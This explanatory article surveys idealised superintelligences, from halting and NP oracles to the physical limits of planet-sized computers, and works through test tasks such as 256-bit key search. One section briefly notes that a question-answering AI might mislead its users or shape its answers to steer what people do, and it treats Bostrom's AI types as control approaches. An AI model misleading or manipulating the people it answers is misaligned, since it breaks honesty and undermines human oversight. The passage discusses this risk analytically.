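# Idealised superintelligences: planet-sized computers, oracles, omniscience and omnipotence

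## What are the idealised superintelligences, and how are they ranked?

An idealised superintelligence is an imagined agent that lacks at least one limit that all real agents have. Its computer may be as big as a planet, or infinitely fast. It may know the exact laws of physics, or every truth, or it may be able to bring about anything it chooses. Philosophers, computer scientists and writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) reason about such agents to tell what is merely hard from what is impossible. If even an agent with far greater abilities cannot do something, presumably no real machine can.

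The oldest version of the idea is a genie, a guru or a god who knows everything and offers to answer one question. In *The NP genie*, Aaronson (2018) observed that the theory of computing yields a range of lesser genies, which know more than any human ever has but do not know everything. One of them can tell whether any given computer program will ever stop running. Aaronson asks what civilisation could do with this odd ability, and whether it would help to cure cancer. Understanding what such a genie knows requires a few definitions from computer science.

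### Programs, problems and oracles

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can carry out without judgement. Computer scientists make this exact with the Turing machine, an imaginary device that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* defines it as a machine with a finite number of states and a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. The machine is always in one of its states, and at each step it reads one square. Its program is a table of rules that specifies, for each combination of state and symbol, what the machine writes in that square, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next.

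A Turing machine is a primitive device, but most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that it can compute anything a mechanical procedure can compute. If so, even a laptop the size of Jupiter couldn't solve a problem that a Turing machine can't. Turing also gave his machine an endless tape and unlimited time, so a function can count as computable even if no real computer could compute it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, some computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

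Much of the theory deals with yes/no problems. A problem here is a family of questions with the same form, such as "is the number n prime?", and a program solves it only if it gives the right answer for every n. Someone who can ask many yes/no questions can still extract a long answer piece by piece. Aaronson compares this to the "hotter" and "colder" hints his parents gave when he and his brother searched the house for presents.

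Some computable problems would take too long to solve in practice. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) explains that this depends on how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, while trying every string of n binary digits takes 2ⁿ. When n is 1,000, the first figure is a million and the second has 302 digits. Aaronson remarks that the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer finishes a search that long.

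The class P contains the yes/no problems that some program solves in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Theorists treat these as the problems that computers can solve efficiently. Aaronson concedes that a program that needs n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient by this standard and is useless. He replies that polynomial growth has coincided with being fast enough in practice so often that theorists became comfortable equating the two.

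The class NP contains the yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an ordinary computer can check quickly. (NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial".) One example is whether a given number has a factor between 2 and some limit k. Finding the factor may be very slow, since the fastest method known in 2011 needed roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps for an n-digit number. But anyone given the factor can confirm it with a single division. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. Aaronson wrote in 2011 that essentially all complexity theorists assume the answer is no, though nobody had proved this.

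The halting problem is harder than any of these. It is the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. The answer is obvious for a program that prints one word and ends, or for one that counts upwards for ever, but for a great many programs it is far from obvious. No program can answer correctly in every case, however long it runs.

An oracle is an imagined device that answers every question of one fixed kind in a single step, with no internal mechanism to examine. An NP oracle determines whether a short proof of the NP kind exists, and a halting oracle determines whether any given ordinary program stops. The article *Alan Turing* traces the idea to Turing's work of 1938 and 1939, in which an oracle performs an uncomputable operation "as if by magic". The same article cautions against treating Turing's oracle as a component of a new class of machines,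 on a par with the basic operation of reading a symbol.

### The other meaning of "oracle"

Writers on AI risk use "oracle" to mean something quite different. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible AI systems by the role that people would give them. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, his "oracle" only answers questions, his "genie" carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and his "sovereign" acts on its own in pursuit of long-range objectives. The first can be called a question-answering AI, which leaves "oracle" free for the imaginary device of computing theory.

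An oracle in the computing sense is correct by stipulation and does no work to reach its answers, whereas a question-answering AI is a program that has to work them out. The summary reprints an old argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that such a system needs goals of some sort to decide how to think, because it must gather knowledge and pick out good answers from an enormous number of possible ones. Unlike a halting oracle, it can make mistakes and might have reasons to mislead.

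"Genie" also has two meanings. Aaronson's genies only answer questions, while Bostrom's genie acts on the world. Bostrom's categories are different approaches to controlling a powerful system, not a ranking by strength. In his account, each kind could more or less emulate the others, so all of them could ultimately achieve the same things.

### The gradings on offer

No single agreed scale of idealised superintelligences appears to exist. There are several partial ones, which different writers drew up for different purposes.

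Aaronson's has the all-knowing genie at the top and the halting genie some way below it. A genie for NP problems in the technical sense comes lower still, and he calls it a pared-down version of the halting genie. The reason is easy to reconstruct. Write a program that tries every candidate proof in turn and stops only if it finds one that works; the halting genie can then tell whether a proof exists. (Aaronson's main interest in the post is a further genie, which answers only by pointing people to evidence that they can check for themselves.)

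Yudkowsky ranks machines. In *Unphysically large finite computer* (2016), he guesses that clever engineering might get about 10^100 computations, a googol, out of the whole universe. He gives no derivation, so the figure is best read as a rough ceiling. Finite computers above that ceiling could not exist if physical law is anything like what it seems to be. A calculation of 10^(10^100) steps would have to outlast proton decay and somehow escape the second law of thermodynamics. His larger example, a tower of powers made of four nines, would need more connected hardware than fits in a Hubble volume, the region where galaxies recede from us more slowly than light.

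A hypercomputer ranks above every finite computer, however large. *Hypercomputer* (Yudkowsky, 2016) defines it as an imaginary device that answers some exact question that arbitrarily large finite computers cannot answer even in the limit. The standard example is a halting oracle, and these oracles come in levels. A level-1 oracle solves the halting problem for ordinary programs. Programs that can consult a level-1 oracle have their own halting problem, which only a higher oracle, at level 2, can solve. Yudkowsky thinks it exceptionally unlikely that anyone will ever find a hypercomputer in the physical world. He treats hypercomputers and unphysically large finite computers as equivalent for practical purposes, since nobody will build either, but distinguishes them because infinite cases bring mathematical pitfalls that finite ones avoid.

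In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) instead consider a superintelligence that has arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large amounts of computing power and memory, but is still bound by the physical laws of our universe. They chose such a strong agent because any limit on its abilities also applies to everything less intelligent. They contrast it with an older ideal from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 described an intellect that could calculate the past and future of the world. Laplace's intellect must know both the exact physical laws and the exact present state of everything they apply to, two requirements that are easy to conflate.

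It is unclear where Heninger and Johnson's agent belongs on Yudkowsky's scale. If physical law limits its computer, the agent is just a very good physical machine, with the googol or so of computations that Yudkowsky allows. But its computer might be unphysically large if physical law limits only what the agent can measure and do. Their argument is mostly about measurement, which suggests the second reading, but their definition permits both. One commenter on the essay objected, with some justification, that it confuses whether a superintelligence would be omniscient with whether there is much room above human ability. His example was an AI that could imitate ten trillion unusually smart people working together at a hundred times human speed, which would be far more capable than humanity without being close to omniscient.

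The most extreme idealisation comes from a design exercise. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, proposes that an AI should stay safe even if it suddenly knew all facts and could directly ordain any possible outcome. Omniscience and omnipotence are separate assumptions, though he makes them together.

### Three dimensions and a partial order

The rankings do not correspond to one another because they vary different things. Aaronson's lesser genies and Yudkowsky's machines differ in computation, meaning how many steps an agent can carry out or which mathematical questions an oracle answers for it. Heninger and Johnson assume ample computation and ask about information, meaning facts about the world that an agent has to observe, such as this morning's air pressure over the Pacific. Yudkowsky's test of omnipotence adds the power to act.

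One agent clearly outranks another if it has at least as much of all three and more of at least one. In many pairs, neither agent outranks the other by this test. The levels therefore form a partial order, meaning that some can be ranked against each other and some cannot.

A halting oracle and a sailor who watched a ship sink cannot be ranked against each other, because each can answer a question the other cannot. The sailor knows where the ship is but cannot solve the halting problem. The oracle can tell whether any program stops, but that depends only on the program and its input, so its answers would be the same wherever the ship lay. Someone could write the ship's last radio signals into a program and use the oracle to help work out what they imply, but if the signals fit two resting places, the oracle could not tell which was the right one.

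Knowledge and power can also exist separately. A being that knows everything may be unable to act, and an agent that could bring about any outcome it named might end an epidemic without knowing what caused it. In practice, a being with knowledge has some influence unless nobody hears it. A question-answering AI that can write blueprints has some power over what people build, and another commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay pointed out that such a system could shape its answers to get people to do what it wants.

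Computation and information also overlap. An omniscient being knows all mathematical truths, so it knows every answer that a halting oracle could give, without having to compute anything. An intermediate ideal is logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of what one already knows. Aaronson opens his 2011 essay with Turing's warning against assuming that the consequences of a fact all "spring into the mind simultaneously with it". A logically omniscient agent would not need a faster computer, but it would still have to look for facts that don't follow from what it knows, such as the location of a ship.

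The idealised superintelligences can't all be ranked in a single order, even by computing power alone. A laptop with an NP oracle could instantly solve search problems that, as far as anyone knows, a planet-sized computer could not. But the planet-sized computer could carry out very long calculations whose results have no known short proof, and the oracle might be of little help with those.

The inference from strong agents to weak ones therefore holds only when the imagined agent at least matches the real one on every dimension. For example, a modest submarine with sonar can perhaps find the ship even though a halting oracle cannot.

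The table below collects the levels. No writer named in it proposes the combined list. The rows are ordered for convenience, so a later row does not always outrank an earlier one.

| Level | What it grants | What it withholds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet-sized computer | A computer with the mass of a planet that obeys known physics | Computation beyond physical limits; facts it has not observed; power beyond its own equipment | Falls under Yudkowsky's physical ceiling |
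| NP oracle | Instant knowledge of whether a short, quickly checkable proof exists | Problems outside its one fixed kind; facts about the world; power to act | Aaronson |
| Unphysically large finite computer | A finite number of steps far beyond what our universe allows | A general solution to the halting problem; facts about the world; power to act | Yudkowsky |
| Halting oracle (a hypercomputer) | Whether any ordinary program stops | Whether programs that use a halting oracle stop; facts about the world; power to act | Aaronson; Yudkowsky |
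| Logical omniscience | Every logical consequence of what the agent already knows | Facts that do not follow from what it knows; power to act | Aaronson |
| Unlimited cognition under physical law | Arbitrarily high cognitive ability, computing power and memory | Perfectly precise measurement; anything physics forbids | Heninger and Johnson |
| Perfect physical knowledge | The exact laws of physics | The exact present state of the world; the computing power to apply the laws | Heninger and Johnson, on Laplace |
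| Omniscience | Every truth | Power to act | Aaronson; Yudkowsky |
| Omnipotence | Power to bring about any logically possible state of affairs | Contradictions; knowledge, unless it comes as a separate grant | Yudkowsky |

### Four test questions

Four concrete tasks help to show how the levels differ.

The first task tests which of the agents could find a secret key. Someone has encrypted a file with a 256-bit key, and the agent has the encrypted file and a passage of the original text. There are 2^256 possible keys, a number with 78 digits. Each key takes only a moment to test, so the only difficulty is searching through so many.

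The next question is whether an agent at each level would be guaranteed to settle Goldbach's conjecture, or only might. The conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers, as 10 is 3 plus 7. One counterexample would refute it. Checking even numbers one at a time could never confirm it, because there are infinitely many, but a proof would cover them all. Finite computers can contribute to proofs of this sort. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of another famous conjecture about primes in November 2026, which he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof ran to about 17 million lines of code, and independent checking programs accepted it.

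The third task is to forecast the weather in a named city 60 days ahead, such as the temperature at noon and whether it will rain. Heninger and Johnson report that small errors in the starting data grow exponentially, so after about ten days present simulations do worse than a guess from historical averages. A better forecast might require a bigger computer, better measurements or more exact laws, and the levels provide these separately.

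The last task is to locate Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which vanished in March 2014 with 239 people on board and is on Aaronson's list of questions for a genie. Satellite data showed that it turned south towards the far southern Indian Ocean, and debris later washed up on the coast of east Africa and on islands in the Indian Ocean. According to KIOS's *12 years on, renewed hunt for missing Malaysia Airlines flight* (2026), the marine robotics company Ocean Infinity, whose contract pays $70 million only if it finds the wreck, searched about 7,571 square kilometres of seabed between March 2025 and January 2026 without finding it. Malaysia extended the contract for another year in June, according to ABC News' *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families' hopes alive* (2026). An answer would be a pair of coordinates, which a search vessel could check.

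## What could a computer the size of a planet do?

A planet-sized computer is the most modest of the idealisations, because it would break no known law of physics. Writers often call it a Jupiter brain. If current estimates are roughly right, one could reproduce the thoughts of every human who has ever lived in a fraction of a second. It still couldn't find a 256-bit key by trying every possibility. Both results follow from limits on what any computer can do with a given amount of matter, energy and space.

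### Limits on heat, speed, memory and delay

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit of information (a single 0 or 1) releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. The simplest case is resetting a memory cell to zero. Afterwards nobody can tell from the cell whether it held a 0 or a 1, but the basic laws of motion never turn two different starting states into the same end state, so the difference must survive somewhere. Usually it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) gives the minimum as 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit at room temperature, and about a hundredth of that at 3 kelvin, the temperature of the cosmic background radiation.

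These amounts are tiny, but they add up. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) reports a calculation by Greg Laughlin, Fred Adams and colleagues that, if computing keeps growing at its current rate, in about a century it will need more power than the total reaching the Earth.

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. Flipping a bit loses none, since flipping it again restores it. The operation AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, loses information because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be rebuilt from reversible steps, so in principle a computer need not release any heat. In practice it must correct errors, which is irreversible because it turns many faulty states into a single correct one.

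Energy also limits speed. Each step of a computation has to move the machine into a physical state that can be reliably told apart from the previous one. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Margolus and Levitin (1998) showed that this takes at least πħ/2E seconds, where E is the system's average energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. A computer can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't change this total, because each processor slows down in proportion. An older bound uses the spread of the system's energy instead of its average. In *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, Levitin and Toffoli (2009) proved that systems can come arbitrarily close to the combined bound, but reach it exactly only when the spread and the average are equal.

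This bound concerns the energy a computer contains, whereas Landauer's concerns the energy it gives off. A reversible computer can take energy from a store, use it to perform an operation, and return it.

Under the Bekenstein bound, a region of radius R that contains energy E can store at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For a sphere with the Earth's mass and radius, the limit is about 10^75 bits. Sandberg warns that other physical constraints set much lower limits. He cites a design that stores one bit in about ten atoms, or about 5 × 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre. An Earth-sized planet built that way would hold about 5 × 10^48 bits.

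Finally, no signal travels faster than light. A message takes 2R/c seconds to cross a sphere of radius R, or about 0.04 seconds for the Earth. According to *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, the average delay between two random points is 36R/35c, roughly half as long. A person would hardly notice this delay, but if the computer's parts switch once every picosecond (a trillionth of a second), each part goes through about 20 billion steps before an average message arrives.

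Sandberg estimates that a humanlike mind running at normal speed could spread over 30,000 kilometres before delays slowed it down. By the same reasoning, a mind running a million times faster would have to fit within 30 metres. A planet-sized computer is therefore easier to imagine as a great many small, fast machines than as one enormous, fast mind. Sandberg suggests that a larger mind could still work in layers, with fast local parts under slower overall direction, as human brains do to some extent.

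### Three estimates

The best-known upper limit comes from the physicist Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), which considers an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass is usable energy, E = mc² gives it 9 × 10^16 joules, and the speed bound then allows 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second. Its memory would hold about 2 × 10^31 bits. By the same calculation, a computer with the mass of the Earth, 6 × 10^24 kilograms, could perform 3.2 × 10^75 operations per second.

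Lloyd himself explains why nobody could build a machine that reaches this figure. In an ordinary computer, nearly all the energy is locked up in the mass of its particles, and only a tiny fraction performs logic. To use the rest, the laptop would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would then look like a plasma at about a billion kelvin. Someone would have to confine this plasma to a litre and control every step of its evolution. Removing errors would be just as hard. Even with fewer than one error in ten billion operations, the laptop would need a power throughput of 4.04 × 10^26 watts, about the total output of the Sun.

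Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is less extreme. If each atomic nucleus stored one bit and the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons did the processing, a kilogram could perform about 10^40 operations per second. The matter would not have to be a plasma, but the estimate still assumes almost perfect control of every atom.

Sandberg works from materials and engineering instead. His planetary design, Zeus, is a sphere of nearly solid diamond-like carbon with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. He calculates that a solid diamond sphere collapses under its own weight at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, so Zeus could not be much bigger. Communication links fill almost the whole interior, and the processors occupy a shell 1,350 metres thick at the surface.

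Sandberg's figure of up to 10^49 operations per second for Zeus does not follow from his own dimensions. Each processing node is 0.3 millimetres across, so the shell has room for about 5 × 10^28 of them, not the 5 × 10^37 he states. At one operation per picosecond each, they would perform 5 × 10^40 operations per second. He adds that each node would probably contain a cluster of processors, which could raise the total by up to twelve orders of magnitude, so the design supports only a very loose estimate.

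Philosophers most often quote a figure of 10^42 operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. It appears in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2001), the draft of an essay published in 2003. Bostrom took it from an unpublished manuscript, *Matrioshka Brains* (Bradbury, 1999), and presents it as a rough estimate that assumes only known designs for molecular machinery. He uses it in his simulation argument, which concludes that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before it can build such computers, civilisations that can build them almost never simulate their ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

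To estimate how many operations it would take to simulate all human mental history, Bostrom starts with the brain. One estimate, scaled up from a well-understood piece of the retina, is 10^14 operations per second. Another, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire, is 10^16 to 10^17. The draft gives a total of 10^32 to 10^35 operations for the simulation, which the 2003 version raises to 10^33 to 10^36.

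Even those numbers look slightly low. If a hundred billion people have each lived for fifty years, their lives add up to about 1.6 × 10^20 seconds. At 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, simulating them would take about 1.6 × 10^34 to 1.6 × 10^37 operations. This barely affects the argument, since a computer performing 10^42 operations per second would still finish in less than 20 millionths of a second. The argument depends more on Bostrom's assumption that copying the brain at roughly the level of individual neurons would be enough. If a faithful copy had to include the internal chemistry of each synapse, it would require more operations.

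### Powering the machine

If every one of those 10^42 operations erased a bit at room temperature, Landauer's limit would require 2.9 × 10^21 watts. Sandberg puts sunlight near the Earth at about 1,000 watts per square metre. The Earth presents a disc of 1.3 × 10^14 square metres to the Sun, so it receives about 1.3 × 10^17 watts. The computer would need about 20,000 times as much. That is still less than a hundred-thousandth of the Sun's total output, so a large enough swarm of solar collectors could in principle supply it.

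Removing the heat would be harder. A body with the surface area of the Earth could radiate that much power only by glowing at more than 3,000 kelvin. But erasing a bit at 3,000 kelvin takes ten times as much energy as at room temperature, which would make the machine hotter still. The temperature would settle at roughly 6,900 kelvin, hotter than the surface of the Sun. Sandberg expects molecular machinery to fail at around 1,000 kelvin.

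A planet-sized computer that runs at 10^42 operations per second must therefore have radiators much larger than itself or perform nearly all its operations reversibly. Sandberg's Zeus uses mostly reversible operations. It runs at 4 kelvin, where it can radiate only 10^10 watts and erase 2.6 × 10^32 bits per second. At the speed he estimates for it, that allows about one erasure in every 10^16 or 10^17 operations. He also sketches a swarm of computers around the Sun that could erase 7.9 × 10^45 bits per second, but messages within it would take 660 seconds on average to arrive.

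### Trying every key

At 10^42 keys per second, the computer would take 1.2 × 10^35 seconds, or nearly 4 × 10^27 years, to try all 2^256 keys (about 1.2 × 10^77). The universe is only about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. On average, the computer would find the right key halfway through, after nearly 2 × 10^27 years. The calculation also underestimates the time, because it counts each test as one operation when a real test takes thousands.

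Trying every possible key suits a planet-sized machine unusually well. Each processor can test its own share of the keys without communicating with the others, so the speed of light hardly matters, and the search needs very little memory. It fails only because there are too many keys. The table applies the same calculation to the other estimates, and its last column gives the longest key length for which each machine could try every key in a year.

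| Machine | Operations per second | Time for 2^256 keys | Longest key in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradbury's planet-mass computer | 10^42 | 4 × 10^27 years | 164 bits |
| Sandberg's Zeus, at the speed he states | 10^49 | 4 × 10^20 years | 187 bits |
| Earth's mass of ordinary matter, at Lloyd's rate | 6 × 10^64 | 61,000 years | 240 bits |
| Earth's mass at Lloyd's ultimate limit | 3.2 × 10^75 | 36 seconds | 275 bits |

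Only the last machine succeeds in a reasonable time, and it would be a planet's mass of perfectly controlled plasma at a billion kelvin. The third machine is hardly more realistic, because it would give off about 400,000 times as much power as the Sun even if only one in a trillion of its operations erased a bit at room temperature.

Energy alone rules out a conventional search. A machine that erased one bit for each key at room temperature would use 3.3 × 10^56 joules in all. Converting the Sun's mass into energy would yield about 1.8 × 10^47 joules, so the search would need the energy from nearly two billion Suns.

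A quantum computer could do considerably better. As Sandberg notes, a quantum method can search n possibilities in about √n steps, which reduces 2^256 to 2^128. However, the steps have to follow one another, so dividing the work among many machines helps less than in an ordinary search, and a hundred machines finish only ten times sooner. With 10^30 quantum processors, each testing a trillion keys per second, the search would take around ten thousand years. Doubling the key length would put the search far out of reach again.

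### Why more hardware adds so little

Each extra bit doubles the number of keys. A computer ten times bigger can therefore search keys only about 3.3 bits longer in the same time, because 2^3.3 is about 10. A thousand planets would add ten bits to the 164 that one planet can search in a year. Searching all 256-bit keys within a year would take nearly 4 × 10^27 planets.

Faster technology would also gain only one bit with each doubling of speed. If computers kept doubling in speed every two years, as they did for decades under the trend called Moore's law, going from 164 bits to 256 would take more than 180 years, even starting from a computer that already filled a planet. Lloyd thought it highly unlikely that the trend could continue for nearly that long.

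Chess is an older example of the same explosion. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 possible lines of play, assuming a game of forty moves by each side and about a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves. At 10^42 lines per second, a planet-sized computer would need 10^78 seconds to go through them. A computer with the Earth's mass, running at Lloyd's ultimate limit, would still need about 10^37 years.

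Even the whole universe would be too small a computer to examine every line of chess in full. Yudkowsky allows the universe a googol of computations, which is too few by a factor of 10^20. Lloyd's later paper *Computational capacity of the universe* calculates how many operations all the matter in the universe could have performed since it began, if every interaction between particles counts as one. A rough version of this calculation, using 3 × 10^52 kilograms of matter and 13.8 billion years, gives about 7 × 10^120 operations. That would be enough to list each line of chess once, but not to play through all eighty moves of each.

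But a planet-sized computer might well play perfect chess without examining all 10^120 lines. Different sequences of moves often lead to the same position, and Shannon estimated that there are only about 10^43 possible positions. A computer could work backwards from finished games, record whether each position is won, lost or drawn, and never analyse the same position twice. At a thousand operations per position, a machine with 10^42 operations per second would finish in about three hours if fetching the records did not slow it down. The table of results would easily fit in a planet-sized molecular memory.

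Chess has a structure that a clever method can exploit. Designers of a good cipher try to leave no such structure, so that a wrong key gives no hint of how close it was. The time needed for a blind search is therefore an upper limit on a problem's difficulty, and the problem is that hard only if no better method exists. For most problems, nobody has proved that there isn't one. The claim that a planet-sized computer cannot find the key also assumes that there is no better method, since an unknown weakness in the cipher could make the search unnecessary.

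The computer's prospects on the other test questions from the previous section are mixed. Checking even numbers faster would not confirm Goldbach's conjecture. A blind search for a proof would make little progress, because in a year the computer could try every string of 164 bits, or about 20 typed characters, and a proof would surely be much longer. It might find one by reasoning as mathematicians do. For the weather and the missing aircraft, it could run finer simulations and reanalyse all the existing data, but it would still need measurements that nobody has made.

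### Do hard problems put a ceiling on intelligence?

Some sceptics conclude that exponential problems limit how far any AI could surpass humans. Many tasks that matter to a planning agent, such as finding the shortest route through a long list of cities, seem to require a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the task. If a planet-sized computer can solve only slightly larger tasks than ordinary computers can, they argue, an AI with far less hardware could hardly do better than people. It would also run into such problems early, for instance when it needed to decrypt something to acquire more hardware.

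The sceptics are right that intelligence does not make every problem tractable. An argument that a superintelligence could do something simply because it is superintelligent fails if the task really requires a blind search through 2^256 cases. Physical limits also rule out endless growth in computing power. *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay by the physicist Roberts for an investment firm, gives as the limiting case a cluster of roughly 10^37 graphics processors, which would collapse into a black hole under its own gravity.

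But humans could still be far below the ceiling on exact solutions to the hardest problems. Within a year, a person trying one key per second nonstop could exhaust a 24-bit key, while the planet could exhaust a 164-bit key. Agents can also avoid hard problems. Someone who wants the contents of an encrypted file can bribe a person who knows the password, and a delivery company does well enough with a route that is nearly the shortest. The sceptics would have to show that the important tasks can't be approximated or avoided in this way, and exponential growth alone doesn't show that.

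If a human brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, as Bostrom estimates, then 10^42 operations per second would be enough to simulate at least 10^25 human minds, more than a million billion for every person alive. The computation needed grows only in proportion to the number of minds, not exponentially. Roberts also doubts that the physical limits will matter in practice for AI as a technology, since humans already reason and do science without graphics processors. He sees the limits mainly as an objection to people who imagine AI as an infinitely powerful god.

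The reply also has a gap, because operations per second do not measure intelligence. Sandberg deliberately leaves out the limits of software, learning and information gathering, and says these might prove harder to overcome than the physical ones. A population of 10^25 simulated researchers would have to share results across a planet, avoid repeating one another's work, and wait for experiments that cannot be sped up. It could clearly do far more than humanity can, at least in fields such as mathematics where most of the work is thinking. How much more is unknown, and may differ greatly between fields.

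## What would instant search, or nondeterministic computation, add?

Instant search would solve search problems that are too large even for a planet-sized computer. With an NP oracle, a laptop could find a 256-bit key in a few minutes. It could also find any mathematical proof of manageable length and the simplest rule that fits a set of data. It would still lack facts that nobody has recorded, and as far as anyone knows it could not plan perfectly against an opponent.

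### Machines that guess

The rules of an ordinary Turing machine allow exactly one action in each situation. The rules of a nondeterministic machine may allow several, and its computation then splits into a branch for each. Given a puzzle with n yes/no choices, the machine guesses each choice in turn, which produces 2ⁿ branches, and each branch then checks its own guesses. The machine accepts if at least one branch succeeds and rejects only if they all fail. Its running time is the length of its longest branch, however many branches there are. The "N" in NP stands for "nondeterministic", because NP contains exactly the yes/no problems that such a machine can solve in polynomial time. The guesses along a successful branch are the short proof that the answer is yes.

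One successful branch is enough for a "yes", but a "no" requires all 2ⁿ branches to fail, and no branch has access to the others. Suppose a host wants to know whether some seating plan will keep every pair of feuding guests apart. A plan that works is a short proof of "yes". Nobody knows a comparably short proof that would always establish a "no", so the question of whether every plan fails probably lies outside NP.

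An ordinary computer with an NP oracle does not have this weakness, because the oracle answers "no" as well as "yes" and the computer can use either answer to choose its next question. It also needs an oracle for only one problem, provided that problem is NP-complete, meaning that an efficient method for solving it would yield an efficient method for every problem in NP. Aaronson lists sudoku, jigsaw puzzles and the travelling salesman's route among the NP-complete problems. Another is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values for its variables makes a logical formula true.

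### From yes/no answers to a solution

The oracle only reveals whether a solution exists. A computer can extract the solution by asking about one part of it at a time, a method that theorists call a search-to-decision reduction. Take a formula with three variables, each true or false, and four conditions that must all hold:

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not A or not C) and (not B or C)

| Question to the oracle | Answer | What follows |
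|---|---|---|
| Can the formula be true at all? | Yes | A solution exists |
| Can it be true if A is true? | No, because C would have to be both true and false | A is false |
| Can it be true if A is false and B is true? | Yes | B can be true |
| Can it be true if A is false, B is true and C is true? | Yes | C can be true |

The solution is A false, B true and C true, and anyone can confirm that it meets all four conditions. The method works because fixing a variable leaves a shorter formula of the same kind, which the oracle can also handle. A formula with n variables takes n + 1 questions, so one with 100 variables takes 101, whereas there are about 10^30 combinations to try.

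The same method finds a 256-bit secret key. The first question is whether any key beginning with 0 turns the known passage of the original text into its encrypted form. This is an NP question, because anyone given such a key could check it by running the cipher. If the answer is yes, the computer keeps the 0. If it is no, the first bit must be 1. The computer repeats this for each remaining bit and has the whole key after 256 questions. (A very short passage might fit several keys, but a few dozen characters are normally enough to identify one.) At one question per second this takes just over four minutes, against nearly 4 × 10^27 years for a planet-sized computer that tries every key. Doubling the length of the key would add about four minutes.

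### Finding proofs

The logician Kurt Gödel described what fast search could do for mathematics long before anyone had defined NP. In a letter of March 1956, *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, he pointed out that a machine can determine whether a statement has a proof n symbols long by trying every string of that length. He asked how quickly the number of steps must grow with n for the best possible machine. If it grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, machines could entirely replace the mathematician's intellectual work on yes/no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. A mathematician would choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the question.

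Aaronson notes that Gödel's question becomes the P versus NP problem if "n or n²" is replaced with any fixed power of n. Urquhart (2010) reports in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that Gödel's letter came to light only around 1989.

Gödel thought it "entirely possible" that such a fast machine exists, but nearly all complexity theorists today disagree. He argued that the known proof methods ruled out only machines that take fewer than kn steps, for some constant k, and that mathematicians had already found comparable shortcuts for other finite problems. He wondered whether testing if a number is prime might be another case, and mathematicians did later find a polynomial-time method for it. But primality is not thought to be NP-complete, and nobody has found a similar shortcut for finding proofs.

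With an NP oracle, the shortcut would not matter. The computer would query the oracle to find out whether a proof of at most a million symbols exists and, if so, extract it bit by bit, using about eight million queries at eight bits per symbol. P versus NP is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes of a million dollars each. Aaronson thinks an efficient method for NP problems would have an excellent chance of solving the other six.

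The oracle would settle Goldbach's conjecture only if a proof or disproof of manageable length exists. A "no" would rule out only proofs below the chosen limit, so the conjecture could still be true. Searching for a counterexample is also hard, because showing that an even number violates the conjecture means ruling out every possible pair of primes, and there is no obvious short proof of that. A single pair is enough to show that a number satisfies it.

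### Finding the rule behind the data

An NP oracle would also help a computer to learn. Given a table of data, the computer can ask the oracle whether the whole table can be reproduced by a circuit, a network of simple logical operations such as AND, OR and NOT, with at most 1,000 operations. The circuit would be the short proof, since anyone could run it and compare the results. If the answer is "yes", the computer tries 500, and if that fails, 750. About ten questions are enough to find the smallest size that works, and the computer can then extract the circuit. The final "no" establishes that no smaller circuit would work.

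In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson (2005) imagined applying this to historical stock prices, the human genome and the complete works of Shakespeare. He found it "entirely conceivable" that people could study the resulting circuits to make a fortune on Wall Street, retrace evolution or even generate Shakespeare's 38th play. He reasoned that we can broadly understand what we can compress, and can predict what we understand. He cites the computer scientist Eric Baum, who argues that much of what people call insight is finding compact descriptions of what they perceive. Aaronson wrote that someone who could always find the most compact description would be almost like a god.

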